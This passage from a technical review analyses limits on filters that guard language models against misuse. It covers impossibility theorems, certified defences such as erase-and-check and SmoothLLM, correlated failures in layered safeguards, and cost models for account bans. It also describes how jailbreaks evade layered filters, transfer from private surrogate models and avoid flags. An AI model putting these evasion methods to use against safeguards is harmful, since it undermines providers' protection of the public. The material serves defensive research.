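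Ball, Gluch and colleagues construct a model that looks for a harmful instruction locked in a puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. This holds for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Two further theorems cover every efficient filter, including those slower than the model, but in both the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

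The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that any company has built one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but reply that flaws which once looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish how likely a provider's own model is to have such a flaw. Commercial models are not designed to search prompts for hidden puzzles. Providers can learn more from the result that a filter using less computation than the main model may fail to work out something the main model can.

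They also prove a limit on filters that see both the prompt and the answer, even filters more powerful than the model. For every model there is another whose answers have harmful consequences, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. This applies only when it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Instructions for a weapon are usually easier to recognise, unless they are in a code that only the user can reverse, as in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem.

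#### Exchange classifiers and probes

Exchange classifiers and probes each change some of the premises:

| Limit | Exchange classifier | Probe inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can judge every program correctly | Still applies | Still applies |
| An answer seen alone may hide a harmful meaning | Proof no longer applies, because the classifier also sees the user's instructions | Proof no longer applies, because the probe sees more than the answer |
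| Harmless answers can add up to a harmful result | Still applies | Still applies |
| A prompt filter much faster than the model misses some prompts | Proof no longer applies, because the classifier also sees the answer | Proof no longer applies, because the probe uses the model's own computation |
| Some harmful answers look harmless to every efficient filter | Still applies | Outside the theorem, which covers only external filters |

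The time-lock construction shows the probe's advantage most clearly. The filter fails because it doesn't have enough compute to solve the puzzle. The model solves it anyway, so the harmful instruction must then be present somewhere in the model's activations, where a probe might find it with almost no extra compute.

The impossibility proof doesn't cover linear probes, but they still aren't guaranteed to detect harm. A linear probe can only detect patterns that a weighted sum of activations reveals, and the model may represent the harm in some other way. Glukhov and colleagues didn't analyse methods that use internal representations, but they expected that reliable detection could be hard to guarantee.

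Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe and that a model's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. Angell and colleagues favour external classifiers over safeguards trained into the model, which seems to contradict this conclusion. The two positions are compatible if neither kind of safeguard is enough by itself.

### Guarantees for the defender

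Proofs can also support a defence. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check for jailbreaks that add text to a harmful request. The procedure uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the provider blocks the prompt.

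Suppose P is a harmful request that the filter recognises in its plain form, and an attacker adds a string α of at most d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, and the filter flags it. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a better string. On average over a set of harmful requests, the guarantee is

detection rate of erase-and-check on P + α ≥ detection rate of the filter on P

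for every α of at most d tokens. To obtain the certified rate, the researchers therefore only had to test the filter on plain requests.

With a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure checks 21 versions of each prompt. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 plain requests from AdvBench, so about 92% of such requests would remain blocked whatever string of up to 20 tokens the attacker added. The proof gives no guarantee for the rest. A smaller classifier trained for this task detected all of its 120 test requests, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 97.5%.

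The guarantee doesn't cover false positives, and each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks is another chance to flag an innocent prompt. In tests with harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, the Llama 2 filter passed 97%. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful, it would catch about nine of the ten and block about 3,000 innocent ones. Anthropic's 2026 system, which covers a much narrower range of subjects, would stop about 50 requests in the same traffic.

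Protection against text in other positions takes more computation. For a 30-token prompt, checking for one added block of up to 20 tokens anywhere requires testing 411 versions. If the attacker can scatter six tokens throughout the prompt, the number is 768,212. In the researchers' tests with scattered tokens, the average time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds without erasing to 28.11 seconds for six tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tried faster procedures that check only some of the possible versions. One examined 30% of the shortened prompts and still caught more than 90% of attacks with nonsensical strings, but it has no guarantee. Those attacks targeted the underlying filter rather than the faster procedure, so an attacker who adapts to the procedure might do better.

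The certificate does not cover a fluent rewrite of a prompt, because the rewrite replaces the original request, P, and erasing text cannot recover it. The filter may still recognise the rewritten version, but this is not guaranteed. The certificate may also not cover a request surrounded by several paragraphs of ordinary prose, because the added text can exceed the length limit. Kumar and colleagues leave certificates for changed requests to future work.

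#### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) give a guarantee in *SmoothLLM* for the perturbation checks described earlier, which alter several copies of a prompt and follow the majority result. They assume that the attacker has added a string to the request and that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of that string change. In experiments with nonsensical strings on two older open models, changing 10% of the characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%.

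If α is now the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, and the provider makes an odd number N of copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose α is 80% and N is 5. At least three of the five copies then fail in 94% of cases, so voting is better than relying on one copy. But if α is only 30%, the figure falls to 16%, which is worse than a single copy. Voting helps only if most altered copies already fail.

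The value of α depends on the assumption about k, which is doubtful even for nonsensical strings. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. Its replacement assumption is that an attack can survive k or more changes with probability ε. If ε is 5% in the example above, the guaranteed value of α falls from 80% to 76%, and the five-copy vote succeeds in at least 91% of cases instead of 94%.

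A fluent rewritten prompt is a much bigger problem because it has no separate string for the provider to damage. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states in its version of the certificate that the proof requires k to be no larger than the number of characters the provider changes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) explains that attacks that work through meaning violate this condition, and that α therefore falls towards zero. The formula then guarantees almost no protection, however many copies the provider makes.

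An attacker with a surrogate can use prompts with or without nonsensical strings. Mu and colleagues' most successful variant used such strings, which the certificates might cover if the strings were short or fragile enough. Neither certificate would apply to their stealthier variant, which didn't use them.

### Perfect protection and the cost of an attack

Under their stated assumptions, the theorems show that no perfect defence exists, but not that every defence leaves attacks too easy. The proofs about filters do not separate a filter that misses one harmful prompt in a million from one that misses half of them, since both are imperfect. They also do not cover how many accounts an attacker would lose while searching for a prompt that works, or whether the resulting answer would be useful.

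Karchmer's theorem comes closest to addressing cost, because a covert learner is efficient and the monitor flags it barely more often than it flags innocent customers. But an algorithm that is efficient in this theoretical sense can still need more queries than anyone could afford, and the theorem doesn't estimate their cost.

Showing that no defence raises the cost of an attack enough to deter attackers would require comparing that cost with the attack's value to them. Suppose a successful jailbreak is worth $5,000 to an attacker whose time costs $50 an hour. A ten-hour attack costs $500 and is worth attempting. A filter that can still be broken, but only after 200 hours, raises the cost to $10,000. That would deter this attacker but not one who valued the result at $50,000. Glukhov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own proofs, and recommend that providers treat misuse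 as a security problem and reduce the risk with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

Only experiments can show how much effort an attack takes. Results so far range from the $3 worth of answers that Mu and colleagues used against GPT-3.5 Turbo to the 660,000 queries that the UK AI Security Institute needed against Anthropic's classifiers. Both results are consistent with every theorem above.

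## Estimates of how several safeguards work together

Providers combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where safety depends on surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. Multiplying the miss rates of two filters gives their combined miss rate only if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But a prompt that gets past one filter may get past the other for the same reason, so the combined miss rate may be higher.

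### Why failure rates do not multiply

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two safeguards that check the same prompt. If p_1 and p_2 are the shares of attacks that get past each one, the share that gets past both is

p_1p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5 and 10% if it is 1. In the last case, the second filter adds nothing.

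*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards miss the same cases, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Combining a judge with fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

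Nobody adapted the actions to the safeguards in this test, and the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar collection. Yang also found that improving one layer does not always improve the whole system. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught none of the dangerous actions that a group of three judges had missed.

If a chat provider's input classifier and exchange classifier are trained on similar data, their failures probably overlap more like those of two judges than those of a judge and a set of rules. Account checks should be less likely to fail on the same attacks because they don't read the prompt.

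Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023, with attacks adapted to each safeguard. Without any of them, the attacks succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests. A separate classifier reduced this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. The researchers then removed the classifier to see how well the remaining six worked together:

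| Six safeguards without the classifier | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate attacks on each | 47% |
| All six, attacked as one system | 57% |

The prediction counted only requests that had succeeded against every safeguard separately, but the real system improved on the best single safeguard by less than half as much as predicted.

Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever safeguards surrounded the model. Differences in difficulty between requests explained 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the classifier. The classifier's strength also depended on the attack. A different attack got past it on 19% of requests instead of 3%, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

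Adding safeguards increased wrong refusals faster than it increased protection. The unprotected model refused 8% of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Testing the seven safeguards separately suggested that together they would refuse 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%. Some safeguards changed what later ones received, and the system refused 23 requests that no safeguard refused by itself. A provider therefore has to test the assembled system both against attacks and for wrong refusals.

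### STACK and its advice to defenders

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a layered system built around the open model Qwen3-14B, with one filter for the prompt and another for the answer. On a set of requests with no legitimate use, the strongest existing attack tested succeeded 0% of the time, while the paper's own attack, designed for layered systems, succeeded 71% of the time. The attacker in this test could see which layer had blocked each attempt and so attack the layers one at a time.

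In a second test, the researchers prepared the part of the attack aimed at the filters on a different system that they controlled. The success rate was 33%. This is the result closest to a stealthy transfer jailbreak, but the surrogate stood in for the filters and had not been trained on the target's answers. The researchers also chose their best candidates by checking them against the target's individual filters, which an outside attacker might not be able to do.

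The test favoured the defender in one respect, because the filters wrongly refused 15% of a set of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept. It favoured the attacker in another, because the output filter judged only complete answers, while many providers check an answer as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against a filter that checks answers this way. They also did not test an exchange classifier. The 71% and 33% figures count a request as a success if any of 40 attempts worked, so they do not show how often an attacker would succeed before the provider noticed.

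They advise providers to make refusals look the same whether a filter or the model produced them, because the attacker needed to know which layer had blocked a request. Providers can also run blocked requests through the remaining stages, so that the response time doesn't reveal the layer either. This should take little extra compute, since providers block only a small share of their traffic.

Preventing transfer is harder. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers keep their filters and closely related ones private, which rules out offering the same filter as a separate moderation service. They also recommend training filters on private data or building them from an unreleased model, to make them less similar to anything an attacker can download. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of safeguard fail together less often, though neither study tested a surrogate distilled from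 the target.

### Closing an account after its first flag

When a filter blocks a request, the provider can also close the account that sent it. A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of drawing a harmful answer if nothing blocks it, and a separate probability d of being flagged and blocked by the filter. The provider closes the account at the first flag.

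Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. The attacker succeeds without a flag with probability s(1 − d), loses the account with probability d, or gets a harmless reply and can try again with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

probability of success before closure = s(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

When d is 50%, an attacker whose prompts work 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding before closure, and one whose prompts work 50% of the time has a 33% chance. The table gives results for other values.

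| Chance that the filter flags an attempt | Prompts work 5% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 82% | 89% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 5% | 9% |

Without account bans, an attacker who could keep trying would eventually succeed, so a ban is very effective against someone with poor prompts. But it works by limiting the number of attempts, and an attacker with a good surrogate has already made most of them in private, so a better surrogate weakens the ban. If every prompt worked on the target, the probability of success would be 1 − d, where d is the filter's detection rate. This is the same as for a single attempt without a ban. The provider can compensate by improving the filter. Raising d from 50% to 90% reduces the stronger attacker's chance of success from 33% to 5%.

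Mu and colleagues' quieter variant gives a rough example. The filter flagged half of the variant's prompts, and 80% of requests succeeded within three prompts. If the attempts were independent, each prompt had about a 42% chance of success. Blocking flagged prompts would then have reduced the success rate within three prompts to about 50%. Also closing the account at the first flag would have reduced it to about 29%.

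#### What the model assumes

The formula treats all attempts as independent, with the same values of s and d, but in practice some requests are easier than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the probability of success vary between requests. In the closure model, such variation slightly lowers the attacker's average chance. If half the requests could never succeed and the other half succeeded 10% of the time, the 4.8% in the example above would fall to 4.5%.

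Variation in the filter's performance matters much more. An attacker's prompts may be so similar that the filter flags all of them or none. If it flagged every prompt from half of the attackers and none from the rest, it would still flag 50% of attempts on average. But the rest could keep trying until they succeeded, so half of all attackers would get a harmful answer, even if their prompts rarely worked.

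The formula also assumes that drawing a harmful answer and triggering a flag are independent. An exchange classifier may be more likely to flag an attempt because the answer is harmful, so the formula may overestimate the chance of success.

Finally, the attacker has only one account and can't replace it. If replacements are available, the average number of accounts lost before the first harmful answer is

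d / (s(1 − d))

With d at 50%, this is 20 accounts for the weaker attacker and two for the stronger one. The ban then makes the attack slower and more expensive, to a degree that depends on how strictly the provider verifies new accounts.

### Counting flagged requests as a cost

The number of lost accounts is a better measure of the attacker's cost than the number of requests. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, made this argument about image filters, such as those that social networks use to detect nudity. They define the cost of an attack as

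cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of requests, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c_0 is the ordinary cost of a request and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary upload.

In a test of a commercial image filter, a standard attack needed 225 requests, and the filter flagged 172 of them. An attack designed to avoid flags needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. Facebook restricts an account after seven violations, so under a similar policy the standard attack would use up about 25 accounts and the stealthier one about 12.

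Two later papers criticised this approach. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that some stealthy attacks are still expensive because they send millions of unflagged requests for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender. The first objection hardly applies to Mu and colleagues' attack, because its preparatory questions cost so little. The second is more relevant, since their most successful variant triggered about 150 flags in attacks on 50 requests.

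Suppose each flag costs the attacker an account and a new account costs $20, a price invented for this example. The most successful variant triggered 3.1 flags per harmful request, including preparation, which would cost $62. If the provider also blocked flagged prompts, at most 4% of requests would succeed, so each harmful answer would cost at least $1,550. The quieter variant triggered 1.5 flags per request, which would cost $30. Between 40% and 70% of its requests would succeed despite blocking, so each answer would cost $43 to $75. The variant that succeeded more often in the original experiment would therefore cost much more per answer if flagged prompts were blocked.

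Debenedetti and colleagues describe transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy, because the attacker sends the target no flagged requests during the search, but note that such attacks succeed less often. For a chat assistant, a count that left out flags on the finished prompts would make the attack appear to trigger none.

A more recent measure, from *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), lowers a successful attack's score according to the number of extra requests sent to the target. It counts flagged and unflagged requests alike, so it can't distinguish a harmless question from a blocked prompt that loses the attacker an account. An attack that needs only one prompt to the target gets the full score, however much work the attacker did on a surrogate.

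### Retraining a filter from the first attacks

A flagged prompt can also stop working for the attacker if the provider learns from it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a provider could block a whole type of jailbreak after observing very few examples. The researchers used six types of attack on three models, including GPT-4o, each with Llama Guard 2 as its input filter. For each type, a language model wrote 1,000 jailbreaks similar to the observed one but for other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the filter on these prompts and ordinary user requests.

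After one observed example of each type, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants kept out of the training data. The retrained filter wrongly refused harmless requests only slightly more often. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter learnt only from the observed jailbreaks, and about 1.3% when it also learnt from the generated ones.

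In the closure model, an attacker whose prompts work half the time has a 33% chance of success before closure against a filter that blocks 50% of attempts. If retraining the filter cut the number of attempts it let through fifteenfold, that chance would fall below 2%. A surrogate may tend to produce similar prompts, and if so, catching one would help the provider block the rest. But Peng and colleagues did not test prompts from a distilled surrogate, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds may find ways around it.

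The defence also depends on the provider recognising the first attack, because otherwise it has nothing to train on. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if it missed it at the time. With a stealthy transfer jailbreak, the provider has no earlier failed attempts to learn from, so the first example may be a prompt that has already worked.

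Peng and colleagues consider rapid response better suited to misuse that requires a long series of answers than to cases where one answer can cause serious harm. Reward programmes can help by finding similar jailbreaks before attackers do, if participants use methods like theirs.

### Arguing that the safeguards are sufficient

Developers can use these measurements in a safety case to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, or that the safeguards reduce the danger from a capable model to a tolerable level.

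Clymer and colleagues work through an argument of the second kind. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, will not use the model to cause more than a set amount of expected harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. This gives a curve relating the number of answers obtained to the time spent evading the safeguards.

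The developer measures bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. Testers keep their accounts in the main test, but each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A second team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, to work out how much time each ban should add.

The developer then calculates how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. If r is the number of answers, Q is the number an unguarded model would supply per day and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards, then

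p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and an unguarded model would supply five a day. The attacker would have them in 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success.

The annual risk is

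risk = a × D × ∫ p_after(t) × f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. In the example, if half of them would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards would prevent about four-fifths of the successes that depend on those answers. The developer compares this risk with an estimate of what would happen without the model, and releases the model only if the increase stays below the threshold.

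#### Inputs that a stealthy preparation would falsify

Of the inputs to these estimates, the delay caused by bans is the most sensitive to whether the attacker has a good surrogate model. In the closure model with a 50% filter, an attacker working by trial and error loses 20 accounts for each harmful answer, while an attacker with a good surrogate loses two. If replacing an account takes two hours, bans add 40 hours per answer for the first attacker and four for the second. A developer who measured only the first attacker would overestimate the second's delay tenfold.

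The argument also requires the red team to be more competent than real attackers and to have at least the same resources. Clymer and colleagues let testers use other AI models and a cash budget, so they are free to build a surrogate. But if none of them does, the test doesn't cover this attack. The developer also extends each tester's curve beyond the test period, which could be misleading here. A tester who spends the first weeks building a surrogate gets no harmful answers in that time and may then get many quickly. A trend fitted to those first weeks would make the safeguards look almost unbreakable.

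The word "novice" is less reassuring than it might seem, because it means someone inexperienced in the field relevant to the harm, such as biology. A novice could still be a skilled programmer, and one with no technical skill might buy a finished prompt. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having the developer offer rewards for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, but that does not help with a prompt that its maker keeps private.

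The developer's plan to correct problems also depends on discovering them. Its daily retraining uses jailbreaks found through its output classifiers, public reports or rewards, and it promises to act within one month of recognising a dangerous rise in risk. In one simulation, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak became available, so a month seemed fast enough. But if the developer took more than two months to discover the jailbreak, the same response would come too late.

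That simulation assumes every novice can use the jailbreak, so a prompt that only one person knows would raise the expected risk much less. But Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and a transfer jailbreak may need only one. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer could make those inputs more realistic by asking part of the red team to build surrogates, counting the preparation time, and measuring bans from the flags that the finished prompts trigger.
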